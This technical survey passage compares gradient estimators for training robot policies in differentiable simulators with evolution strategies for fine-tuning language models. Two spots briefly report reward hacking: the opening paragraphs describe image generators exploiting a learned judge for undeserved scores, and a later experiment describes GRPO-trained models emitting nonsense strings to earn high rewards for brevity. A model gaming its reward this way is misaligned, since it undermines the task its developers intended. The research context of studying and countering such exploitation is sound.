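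Later methods have had more success with variety. According to Liu, He and Li, DiverseGRPO clusters the images for each prompt by content and gives a bonus to those in small clusters, which raised a measure of diversity by 13 to 18 per cent without lowering quality. GARDO, also in their survey, adds a penalty where the judge's score is uncertain, because a generator can most easily get undeserved scores there.

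Many of these tests use a second learned judge to detect when a generator exploits the first. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from the same network, OpenCLIP-H, so they may make the same errors, and a generator that exploits one could also score well on the other.

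## Simulated robots in contact: gradients that exist but mislead

An image generator builds its output through many small steps, and backpropagation can run through all of them. A robot simulation has the same structure. At each step, a program takes the current positions and velocities of the robot's parts, applies the forces from its motors, and computes the positions and velocities a fraction of a second later. The policy, a neural network, chooses the motor commands, and the reward might be how far the robot walks.

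Policy training usually treats the simulator as a black box. The policy adds random noise to its commands, many copies of the robot run in parallel, and training applies the score-function estimator to their rewards, as it does for language models. A differentiable simulator also provides derivatives of the physics, which its developers get through automatic differentiation or derive by hand. Training can then use the pathwise gradient, which is computed by differentiating the reward through every step of the motion with the noise held fixed. Robotics papers often call the pathwise estimate "first-order" and the score-function estimate "zeroth-order".

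Pathwise gradients already work for drones in free flight, and according to *DiffContact* (2026), policies trained this way have flown on real hardware. The gradients a simulator returns may not help with walking, pushing and grasping, because these involve contact.

### What a collision does to the slope

Suppose a ball starts at position 0 and rolls at speed θ towards a wall at position 1, where it bounces back without losing speed. After two seconds, a ball slower than 0.5 hasn't reached the wall and is at 2θ. A faster ball has bounced and is at 2 − 2θ. The slope of the final position is 2 below θ = 0.5 and −2 above it, so it has a kink there, like a ReLU. The final velocity is worse, because it jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 at that point.

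The simulator can add its own error. Suppose it moves the ball in steps of 0.1 seconds and reverses the velocity at the end of the step in which the ball reaches the wall. At θ = 1.05, the ball moves right for ten steps and left for ten, so it ends at exactly 0. It ends there at every speed from 1 to 1.11, so backpropagation correctly computes a slope of 0 for the program, although the true slope for the ball is −2. Just above 1.11, the ball reaches the wall one step earlier, and its final position jumps to −0.22. Some simulators avoid this error by computing the moment of impact within the step.

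Other jumps come from the physics itself. A ball that just clears a wall flies on, while a slightly slower one drops at the foot of the wall. The slope may also be zero before contact, because moving a robot's finger by a millimetre doesn't move a cup 1 cm away. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, gives the example of a ball that comes to rest on a table. It ends in the same place whatever height it fell from, so the slope of its final position with respect to that height is zero, whatever method of differentiation the simulator uses.

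### Zero on every sample

Suppose the reward is 1 if θ + 0.1ε is positive and 0 otherwise, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, θ could be a throwing command, with a reward of 1 if the ball clears the wall. At θ = 0, half of all attempts succeed. The average reward is a smooth S-shaped curve in θ, and its slope at 0 is 0.399/0.1 = 3.99, where 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at its centre.

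Like the coin's reward in the first section, this one is flat on both sides of its jump, so the pathwise estimate is 0 on every sample. Averaging more samples doesn't help, and the error can't be detected from the variance, which is also 0.

The score-function estimate is the reward minus a baseline, times ε/0.1. With a baseline of 0.5, a success gives 5ε and a failure gives −5ε. Since ε is positive for successes and negative for failures, every sample gives 5|ε|. The average is 3.99, the correct value. The standard deviation is 3.0, so an average over 100 samples is typically off by 0.3.

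Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps. Suppose the reward rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a stretch 0.001 wide, centred on 0. Its slope is 1,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. Each sample has a 0.4 per cent chance of landing on the ramp, so the pathwise estimate averages 1,000 × 0.00399 = 3.99 and is now unbiased. But the chance that 100 samples all miss the ramp is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67 per cent, and then the estimate and its measured variance are both 0 again. There is a 27 per cent chance that exactly one sample hits the ramp, which makes the estimate 10. The true standard deviation of a single sample is 63, so matching the accuracy of 100 score-function samples would take about 44,000 pathwise ones.

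Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analysed both the jump and the ramp in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* They called the ramp's problem "empirical bias", meaning that the estimate is right on average, but in most samples of a practical size it is wrong and looks precise. Their physical example was friction, which reverses abruptly when a sliding object changes direction. Simulators often replace this reversal with a ramp, and a narrower ramp is more realistic but makes the empirical bias worse.

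### Long runs

The slopes of successive steps multiply, so a long simulation can magnify a small difference enormously. A system that keeps doing this is chaotic, and a robot that repeatedly hits the ground can be chaotic in this way.

Chaos gives the reward fine ripples. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss made of a shallow bowl, (x/10)², and ripples of height 0.1. Suppose the ripples are 0.1 sin(100x) and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shifts x. The noise averages the ripples away, so at x = 1 the average loss has the slope of the bowl, 0.02. But the slope of the ripples swings between −10 and 10, so the pathwise estimates have a standard deviation of about 7. The standard deviation of the score-function estimates depends on the height of the ripples, not their slope, and is about 0.24 with a good baseline. Averaging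 enough samples to reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, the size of the slope, takes about 125,000 pathwise samples or 140 score-function ones. Finer ripples of the same height increase the number of pathwise samples needed but not the number of score-function samples.

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) had run into this problem a few years earlier in *PIPPS*, when they trained a policy to swing up and balance a pole on a cart using a learned model of the motion. Moving the policy's parameters a certain distance in a random direction raised the variance of the pathwise gradient about 400,000-fold. They estimated that an accurate gradient there would take 400 million simulated runs, although the average reward was still a smooth function of the parameters.

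Metz and colleagues tested the Ant, a four-legged robot in Google's simulator Brax. Over a few steps, the loss changed smoothly with the policy's parameters, but over longer runs it became extremely jagged. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the run, even though averaging over the policy's random choices made the loss look smooth. They also found the problem in two systems without robots:

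- In the first, a neural network learned to act as the optimiser for a small digit classifier, and the gradient had to pass through the classifier's training.
- The second was a simulation that packs discs of two sizes into a box, with the size of the smaller discs as the parameter.

In both, the growth depended on where in parameter space it was measured. For the Ant, multiplying the policy's initial weights by 0.01 kept the gradient from exploding.

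When Metz and colleagues trained the Ant by backpropagating through 400 steps, they found no useful policy, even after an extensive search for good settings. Capping the gradient's length didn't help, because a capped gradient still points in a nearly random direction. PPO, which doesn't use the simulator's gradients, easily beat every run that used them.

Suh and colleagues saw the same reversal on a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, where the variance of the pathwise estimate overtook that of the score-function estimate as the run got longer. They also proved an upper limit on the score-function estimate's variance that grows with the number of steps and inputs but doesn't depend on how steep the simulator's slopes are.

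### Combining the two estimates

Parmas and colleagues proposed averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the less noisy one. If g₁ is the pathwise estimate with variance V₁ and g₀ the score-function estimate with variance V₀, the combination is

αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀, with α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁).

If V₁ is 1 and V₀ is 9, then α is 0.9, and for independent estimates the combination has a variance of 0.9, lower than either estimate alone. The total propagation algorithm applies this rule at every step of the backward pass, so it can use the pathwise gradient over short stretches even when that gradient is useless over the whole run. With 300 simulated runs per update, it learned to balance a unicycle in 94 per cent of experiments, compared with 80 per cent for the pathwise gradient and 47 per cent for the score-function gradient.

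The rule relies on measured variances, which are usually wrong on the ramp. The true variances there are about 4,000 for the pathwise estimate and 9 for the score-function estimate, so α should be 0.002. But in two thirds of cases, 100 pathwise samples have a measured variance of 0, so α is 1 and training uses only the pathwise estimate, which is wrong.

Suh and colleagues therefore added a safeguard. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, e an upper limit on the error of the score-function estimate, and γ the error the user will accept. The combination's error is at most e + αB, so their method caps α at (γ − e)/B. With B = 4, e = 0.6 and γ = 1, α can be at most 0.1. If there are too few samples to bring e below γ, the method uses only the score-function estimate.

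They compared the three estimates on small problems:

- **Throwing a ball past a wall.** The pathwise gradient got stuck where the reward was flat. The other two found the best throw.
- **Hitting a pivoting bar with a ball to make it spin.** The pathwise gradient moved the aim towards the end of the bar until the ball missed, and training never recovered. The others settled on a safer aim, because some of their random samples missed the bar and so lowered the average reward.
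- **Pushing one block with another.** The simulator modelled contact as a spring. The pathwise gradient did better with a soft spring, and the score-function estimate did better with one 100 times as stiff.
- **Moving a box by friction.** The pathwise gradient improved fastest at first, then got much worse because it didn't register the drop in friction when one object slid off the other.
- **Returning balls with a paddle.** The policy had 21 parameters and each run lasted 200 steps. The pathwise gradient produced a policy that missed many of the balls.

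The combined estimate matched the better of the two on the pushing task, but on the friction and paddle tasks it was only slightly faster than the score-function estimate alone. These tests show that pathwise gradients can fail, but the tasks are much simpler than making a robot walk.

### Measurements on a chain of springs

Shu and colleagues list four ways a gradient can stop being useful and measure each on a chain of point masses connected by springs. In most of these tests, the parameters are the spring stiffnesses, and the loss is the squared distance between the chain's final shape and a target shape.

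One problem arises when a simulator stops its solver before reaching the solution. Simulators of stiff materials usually find the next state by solving an equation, since computing it directly from the current state would require very short time steps. The solver approaches the solution in repeated sweeps, and real-time simulators typically stop after one to ten. The software can differentiate either the sweeps that ran or the equation they were approaching. Suppose the equation is x = x/2 + θ, whose solution is 2θ. Starting from x = 0, one sweep gives θ and two give 1.5θ, so their slopes with respect to θ are 1 and 1.5, while the slope of the exact solution is 2. With many parameters, each slope can be off by a different factor, which changes the direction of the gradient.

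Shu and colleagues compared the two gradients on a chain of 24 masses. They measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With the stiffest springs, one to ten sweeps gave a cosine between 0.1 and 0.3, and the difference between the gradients was larger than the gradient itself. The two agreed only after hundreds of sweeps. With soft springs, two sweeps were enough, so a test on soft material could easily miss the problem.

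They then tested whether the wrong direction matters, using a shorter chain with softer springs and 40 random starting problems. They ran 120 steps of gradient descent on each problem with each gradient. The table shows the median remaining loss as a percentage of the initial loss.

| Sweeps per step | Target from the same solver: gradient of the sweeps | Same target: gradient of the equation | Target from a fully converged solver: gradient of the sweeps | Same target: gradient of the equation |
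|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11 | 15 | 97 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 89 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 46 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

When the same unfinished solver had produced the target, the equation's gradient optimised about as well as the gradient of the sweeps that ran, from two sweeps up, even though its direction was badly wrong (median cosine 0.51 at two sweeps and 0.61 at four). When the target came from a fully converged solver, the equation's gradient did far worse at up to four sweeps. Shu and colleagues suggest that the equation's gradient is good enough if the true stiffnesses reproduce the target in the simulator, but that training needs the gradient of the sweeps that ran if it has to choose slightly wrong stiffnesses to offset the solver's error. Data from a real object would be closer to the second case, because no simulator reproduces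 reality exactly.

The paper states several limits to this result. Every update had the same relative length, so the test compared only directions. An optimiser that also uses the gradient's length might rank the two gradients differently. Forty problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either gradient. Changing the number of sweeps also changed the same-solver targets, so the rows in that part of the table aren't directly comparable.

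Rounding error can also change a gradient's direction, even when the software differentiates exactly what it ran. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in double precision (64 bits) and in single precision (32 bits), which is common on graphics processors. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was close to 1 for runs of up to 40 steps. It fell to 0.79 at 80 steps, an angle of about 38 degrees, then to 0.64 at 160 steps and 0.48 at 320. The losses at the two precisions differed by at most about 0.02%.

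To find the source of the error, Shu and colleagues switched one part of the calculation at a time from double to single precision. The cosine stayed above 0.999 when only the slopes were in single precision, but fell just as before when only the motion was. So the error comes from tiny differences in the motion, to which the gradient is much more sensitive than the loss. The usual check for exploding gradients would miss this, because the sensitivity of the chain's position to the stiffnesses varied only by a factor of 15 over 300 steps. On other hardware, the last two cosines were 0.65 and 0.25, so the drop is reproducible but its exact size isn't. They didn't test whether training suffers when the precision changes the gradient's direction, and their solver experiment shows that it may not.

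The other two measurements involve collisions and take the gradient of the chain's total contact energy with respect to its launch velocity. When the chain bounced between two walls, tiny differences in launch velocity made the gradients spread out. The spread grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps, doubling roughly every 200. With only one wall, the chain bounced once and the spread did not grow. Shu and colleagues don't claim that this is chaos, because they didn't measure how fast nearby motions separate.

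The gradient was also exactly zero for the 5 of 60 tested launch velocities that were too slow to reach the wall. This doesn't show that training fails there, because if the goal is to minimise contact energy, a chain that never touches the wall is already a perfect solution. The flat region is harmful in tasks that require contact, such as picking up the cup.

A further test compared both gradients with a random search that used only loss values. The test was a single step with stiff springs, four sweeps and a target that the simulator couldn't reproduce. Optimizing with the gradient of the sweeps left 27 per cent of the loss, and optimizing with the gradient of the equation left 76 per cent. The random search left between 36 and 45 per cent, depending on its budget. It beat the equation's gradient on all 20 problems but lost to the gradient of the sweeps on 19 of 20 when both had the same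 computing budget. Shu and colleagues want every paper on a differentiable simulator to include a comparison of this kind. A chain of 24 masses is an easy case for random search, however, because it has only 23 stiffnesses to adjust.

The chain is a small test system, and Shu and colleagues note that it illustrates these effects but does not show how common or large they are in full-scale simulators.

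### Bias or variance?

Jumps bias the pathwise gradient, while chaos and stiffness make it noisy. Which problem matters more for robots affects what developers should fix. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 experiments and then ran standard robot benchmarks.

They confirmed that empirical bias is real. On the friction and paddle tasks, weighting by variance alone stalled, as did the pathwise gradient. But the 2022 safeguard was hard to use because the acceptable error γ had to be set from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. With few samples, the method also often fell back on the score-function estimate even where the pathwise one was better.

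The replacement test checks whether the variance of the slopes is consistent with the variance of the rewards. If the reward is roughly quadratic near the current parameters, rewards that vary widely imply slopes that vary too. In the jump example, 100 samples give rewards of 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.25. At the usual setting, the test then requires the slopes to have a variance of at least 35, apart from an allowance for sampling error. The measured variance is 0, so the test fails and training uses only the score-function estimate. The method has one main setting, and the same value worked on every task in the 2022 experiments.

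On the robot benchmarks, detecting bias made little difference. Onoda and colleagues trained a cart-pole, a one-legged Hopper and the Ant, making contact 50 times as stiff as usual for the Hopper and 10 times for the Ant. Their best method on these tasks, IVW-H, does not test for jumps. It computes a separate α for each time step and each motor command, using the variance across the robots running in parallel. This helps because an early command affects more later steps than a late one does, so the noise in their slopes differs.

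IVW-H got the highest reward on the Ant and the Hopper, while the 2022 method did no better on the Ant than plain variance weighting, even after tuning. Even in the stiff version of the block-pushing task, where bias had been expected, the stiffness mainly caused variance.

Onoda and colleagues limit their conclusion to the three simulated robots they tested. Parmas, who introduced the weighting in 2018, co-wrote the paper. Shu and colleagues add that better results from lower variance don't show that chaos caused the variance, and don't settle the question for robots in general. Still, the simulators' contacts in these tests were steep but rarely produced a wrong estimate with no measured variance, as in the ramp example. That remains a risk on tasks with sharp edges, where the variance weighting stalled.

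### Shorter horizons

The most direct remedy for long products of slopes is to shorten them, which Metz and colleagues did for the Ant by blocking the gradient at regular intervals during the 400-step run. With short intervals, the robot learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, and with long ones it learned nothing. It learned to walk only within a narrow range in between. As with image generators, this truncation biases the gradient, here by omitting every effect that takes longer than the interval to appear.

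Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), a method from 2022, reduces this bias with a critic that predicts the reward after the cut. Training differentiates through the simulator within the window and through the critic's prediction at its end. The quality of the gradient depends on the critic, which has to be trained at the same time.

A critic can also help when the reward itself jumps. In *ABPT*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drones to race through gates. Part of the reward depended on the distance to the gate and had a slope. The rest was a fixed bonus for passing the gate, which backpropagation ignores just as it ignores the jump in the worked example. Plain backpropagation did worst of the four methods compared. SHAC, which uses a critic, did better but stayed well behind PPO, which doesn't need a slope.

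Their own method averages the SHAC gradient with the slope of the critic's prediction at the start of the window. The critic learns from total rewards, including the bonus, so its slope can point towards the gate. The method reached the highest reward on all four of their drone tasks and took about as long as PPO on the racing task. It also rewards varied actions and restarts runs from states the drone has already visited, so not all of the gain comes from the better gradient.

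Li and colleagues also tried earlier methods that mix pathwise and other estimates, but these took extremely long to train because they estimate variances at every step. IVW-H avoids most of this extra time by using the robots already running in parallel, so training takes about as long as with the pathwise gradient alone.

### Smoothed contact

A simulator can also soften contact, for example by modeling the ground as a soft spring or by starting the ground's push slightly before the foot lands. The slopes then become gentler and can be nonzero before contact, but the simulation becomes less realistic. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) reports that soft contact lets feet sink into the ground and that policies trained this way don't transfer to real robots.

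The alternative is to keep hard contact in the forward run and soften only the backward pass, much as the straight-through estimator does for rounding. *Bundled Contact Gradients* smooths the gradients at each contact by averaging over small random perturbations. Policies trained this way performed dynamic movements on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot without further training. Shu and colleagues describe a similar approach for a four-legged robot. A non-differentiable simulator produces the motion, and a much simpler model, which treats the robot as a single rigid body, supplies the gradient.

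As with the straight-through estimator, the resulting vector may not be the gradient of any objective, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply. If the backward pass uses a separate model, developers also have to keep it consistent with the forward model.

With better contact gradients, training may need very little data per update. *DiffContact* trained walking policies with a single simulated run per update and transferred them directly to hardware, while two other recent methods with modified contact gradients used 64 and 128 robots in parallel. Such results show that imperfect gradients can train working robots, but they don't show that the gradients were unbiased, as Shu and colleagues point out about earlier transfers to hardware.

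## Language models tuned by random changes to their weights

Policy gradient methods treat a checker or simulator as a black box, but they still backpropagate through the model to find how to make a sampled action more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) skip the backward pass. They make copies of the model with random changes to all the weights, score each copy, and move the model's weights towards the changes that scored well.

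### The update and its derivation

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to every weight of language models with billions of parameters. One update of their method goes as follows:

1. For each of N copies, draw a list ε of random numbers, one per weight, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Add σε to the weights θ, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the changes.
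3. Let each copy answer the same batch of questions and record its average reward R.
4. Subtract the average reward of all the copies from each R and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the copy's z-score.
5. Multiply each copy's ε by its z-score, average over the copies, multiply by a step size α and add the result to θ.

If three copies answer 30, 36 and 42 per cent of the questions correctly, their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update adds a fraction of the third copy's changes to the model and subtracts the same fraction of the first copy's changes.

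The update estimates the gradient of a smoothed reward, J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], where E is the average over ε. Let x = θ + σε be the weights of one copy and p(x) the probability density of drawing them. The score-function estimator applies as it did to sampled texts, with the weights as the random choice instead of the tokens, so ∇J is the average of R(x) ∇log p(x) over the copies. For a normal distribution, log p(x) is −‖x − θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

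∇J = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε].

Nothing here differentiates R, so R may be any function with a finite average, including one that jumps.

The reward can even depend on several separate outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES for a reward that compares a model's answer to a question with its answer about whether it knows the answer. A policy gradient could also handle this by treating the two outputs as one rollout, but ES doesn't need this change.

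Qiu and colleagues include the factor 1/σ in α. The average reward they subtract serves as a baseline. As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives every update nearly the same length, whether the copies' rewards differ a lot or hardly at all.

Tuning by random changes predates the popularity of backpropagation. Ingo Rechenberg's 1965 version compared one parent with one changed copy and kept the better (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, 2026). Natural evolution strategies later replaced this selection with a weighted sum over all the copies. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI scaled the method to deep networks that control simulated bodies and play video games. They used populations of more than a thousand copies and got results comparable to reinforcement learning. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, a minimal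 version for language models. It scores a single pair of copies, θ + σε and θ − σε, on the cross-entropy of known answers, so each update takes two forward passes.

### Thirty copies on an arithmetic puzzle

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each update tested 30 copies of the model on 200 training questions. The copies always chose their most likely token, so their scores differed only because of their weights. Over 500 updates the copies wrote 3 million answers, and PPO and GRPO were allowed the same number. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 new puzzles that each model solved, for four of the seven models.

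| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES used the same settings for all seven models (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005). For PPO and GRPO, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model and kept the best. They consider this a disadvantage for ES. But they found that PPO and GRPO made little progress unless these settings were right, and the best of four combinations could still be much worse than the best possible.

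A second experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. Without a strong enough KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned high rewards. ES never did this, and its reward varied far less between runs. However, the experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

### Replications and forgetting

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO on four tasks, using Qwen3-4B and 200 training questions per task. They tried three settings for ES and ran GRPO without a KL penalty at four learning rates. The answer counts in the table are calculated from their settings.

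| | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (per cent) | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry questions | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Answers written in training | | 40,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Arithmetic relative to GRPO | | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

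With 300 updates, ES scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher on all four tasks, but it used eleven times as much arithmetic. Part of its lead may be luck. In a repeat with three runs each, ES scored 74.5 per cent on Countdown with a standard deviation of 0.7, and GRPO scored 69.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.9. The smaller spread for ES agrees with the earlier report that it gives more consistent results.

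Both groups also trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Countdown. GRPO reached 37.8 per cent in Hoy and colleagues' single run and 39.4 in Qiu and colleagues' table, although Qiu and colleagues allowed it 3 million answers. ES reached 37.4 after 100 updates in the replication and 51.6 after 500 in the original. GRPO seems to level off early on this model, while ES is slower but keeps improving. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES usually needs less than 20 per cent of the evaluations to match the other methods, but 20 per cent of 3 million is 600,000, and GRPO itself may have needed far fewer to reach the same level.

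ES also harms abilities outside the training task more than GRPO does. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates each. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with ES but rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The Llama model's Countdown score fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent as ES training moved on to the other tasks, but rose slightly with GRPO. With 300 updates per task, ES caused much more forgetting.

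Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, had already criticised the original study for relying mostly on one data set and for not examining how models degrade. They found substantial forgetting in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In support of ES, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), who work in the same laboratory as Qiu, moved the comparison to mathematical reasoning benchmarks in *Beyond the Best Guess*. They presented ES as a way to raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

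### A direction that is almost all noise

None of this should work so well according to the theory in the first section. For a smooth reward, a gradient estimated from N random directions in a space of d parameters has a cosine of about √(N/d) with the true gradient. With 30 directions and 7 billion parameters, the cosine is 0.000065, so the estimate is almost exactly perpendicular to the true gradient.

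Dailey and colleagues work out what this means for a single update. In the best case, it moves the model a distance α along the gradient and about α√(d/N) sideways. With α = 0.0005, that is 0.0005 in the useful direction and 7.6 in useless ones, a ratio of about 15,000. The expected change in the reward is roughly

α‖g‖ − (α²/2N) × C,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the reward's total downward curvature, added up over all directions. Sideways movement costs nothing where the reward is flat. If the reward curved equally in every direction, C would be proportional to d and the penalty would swamp the gain. If it curves in only a few, C is small, and the model can drift a long way without harm.

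Suppose only 100 of the 7 billion weights affect the reward. The cosine over all the weights is still tiny, but over those 100 it is about 0.5, and the rest of the update moves weights that don't affect the reward. The number of directions that affect the reward therefore takes the place of d, as E did in Peng and colleagues' bounds.

Several findings suggest that fine-tuning is like this. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed that training only a small number of combined parameters can work as well as training all of them. Qiu and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason that 30 copies of the model are enough.

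Hoy and colleagues tested the flatness more directly. If the reward were flat in every direction, ES would move the weights in a random walk, and their squared distance from the starting point after T updates would be α²Td/N. For Qwen3-4B with α = 0.00075 and 100 updates, the predicted distance was 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving the weights a distance of 1.0. Over 500 updates, the squared distance under ES grew at 96 per cent of the predicted rate for Qwen and 102 per cent for Llama.

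ES and GRPO changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Yet models on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves, as one would expect if the landscape is flat over the long distance between them.

The same figures can be used to estimate how steep the reward must be in the directions that matter. A hundred updates move the model at most 100 × 0.00075 = 0.075 along the gradient. Countdown accuracy rose by 55 points, so if the linear approximation holds, every 0.01 moved along the gradient added about 7 points. A copy's random shift in that direction is typically 0.0015, which changes its score by about one point. ES has to detect differences of this size among 30 copies, which it can do only roughly with 200 questions.

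Dailey and colleagues also measured how the gain from one update depends on the number of copies, using saved versions of a model that was learning to solve small Sudoku puzzles. The gain rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 30. Adding more copies still shortened the sideways movement but didn't improve the reward further.

The sideways movement can still harm other abilities, because a direction that is flat for Countdown may not be flat for general knowledge. Hoy and colleagues found that moving along the ES change degraded other abilities much as moving in a random direction did. By their formula, using ten times as many copies would cut the distance from 87 to about 28 but take ten times the computation. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the near-right angle as a defect that makes training unstable, and proposes searching a much smaller space chosen to contain directions relevant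 to the task.

### Is thirty a threshold?

MeZO works with one pair of copies, so 30 can't be a general minimum. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute most of the difference to the reward and the z-scores. MeZO's cross-entropy changes a little whenever the weights do, but a count of right answers often stays the same. If both copies in a pair get the same number right, that pair contributes nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 50 per cent of pairs tied with 4 questions and 22 per cent with 16.

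Even so, two pairs with 16 questions would both tie only about 5 per cent of the time, so ties alone don't explain why small populations fail. With two pairs, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, so a one-question difference in score moves the model as far as a ten-question difference. Training then becomes a series of large, mostly random steps.

Cho and Han ran ES with two pairs on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two tasks. Accuracy collapsed towards zero every time they used z-scores, but never when they used raw differences, which improved it wherever the starting model was reasonably good at the task. Raw differences also shrink as the copies perform more alike, so the model stops drifting. The runs lasted only 200 updates, and they don't claim that two pairs are enough in general.

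### Good models close by

Another explanation is that a large pre-trained model has many better models close to it in weight space, so even a few random guesses find some. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured this by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had a larger share of noisy copies that beat the original on a given task. Most of these copies were better at one task but worse at others.

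They then dropped the iterations. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of the model with random weight changes, keeps the 50 that score best on the training questions, and answers each new question by a vote among them. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It failed on GPT-2 and on models without pre-training, and began to work well at around 1.5 billion parameters.

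Voting accounts for much of this result, since the best single copy did substantially worse, and PPO, GRPO and ES also improved when given 50 votes. Some of the improvement also came from the format of the answers. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model with RandOpt scored 86.7 per cent. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. Voting also takes 50 passes per question, though Gan and Isola kept most of the gain on GSM8K by training one model on the winning copies' answers.

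The presence of better models nearby can't be the whole explanation for ES, because ES keeps improving the model even when none of the sampled copies is better. Dailey and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Sudoku and Countdown, using all 800 training problems in every update. At first, many of the 30 copies beat the current model. Later, none did, sometimes for hundreds of updates, but the model kept improving. By the end of the Sudoku run, copies made with the usual σ scored several standard deviations below the model they came from.

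This is possible because random changes to billions of weights all have nearly the same length. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001, the length is about 84 and varies by less than a thousandth of a per cent. If the current model scores 80 per cent, the changed copies might score 68, 70 and 72. All three lose about 10 points because they are so far from the current model, and their scores differ mostly because the changes have different directions. The z-scores remove the shared loss and keep the differences.

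When Dailey and colleagues made the changes smaller, cutting σ to 0.00025 or 0.0001, some copies scored higher than the current model, but training progressed much more slowly. Tiny changes to the weights flip individual answers more or less at random. These flips outweigh the effect of the direction when σ is small, and curvature outweighs it when σ is large. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving only towards the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled to the usual length. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average.

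Dailey works in the same laboratory as Qiu. The effect is strongest when every update uses the whole training set, as in these tests. With smaller batches, more copies beat the model by chance, depending on which questions are drawn. The finding isn't specific to language models, since the same thing happened to a network with 60,000 parameters that learned to read handwritten digits, starting from random weights.

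### Avoiding the noise of sampled answers

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES does well because it draws its random numbers once per copy of the model, while a policy gradient draws one for every token. In the coin-toss example for language models, the noise from these per-token draws grew with the length of the rollout. A copy that always picks its most likely token avoids this noise, however long its answer.

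They say that direct evidence for this is still missing, and the replication gives little support. GRPO sampled every token and still came close to ES with a fifteenth as many answers as 100 ES updates used. However, Hoy and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and any advantage of this kind should show up at much greater lengths, so their experiments can't settle the question.

### EGGROLL: a million cheap copies

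Graphics processors handle many questions at once by multiplying them all by the same weight matrix. ES is slow on them because each copy of the model has its own matrix, so the processor has to move a great deal of data for each multiplication. Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by giving each copy many questions, which limits the number of copies.

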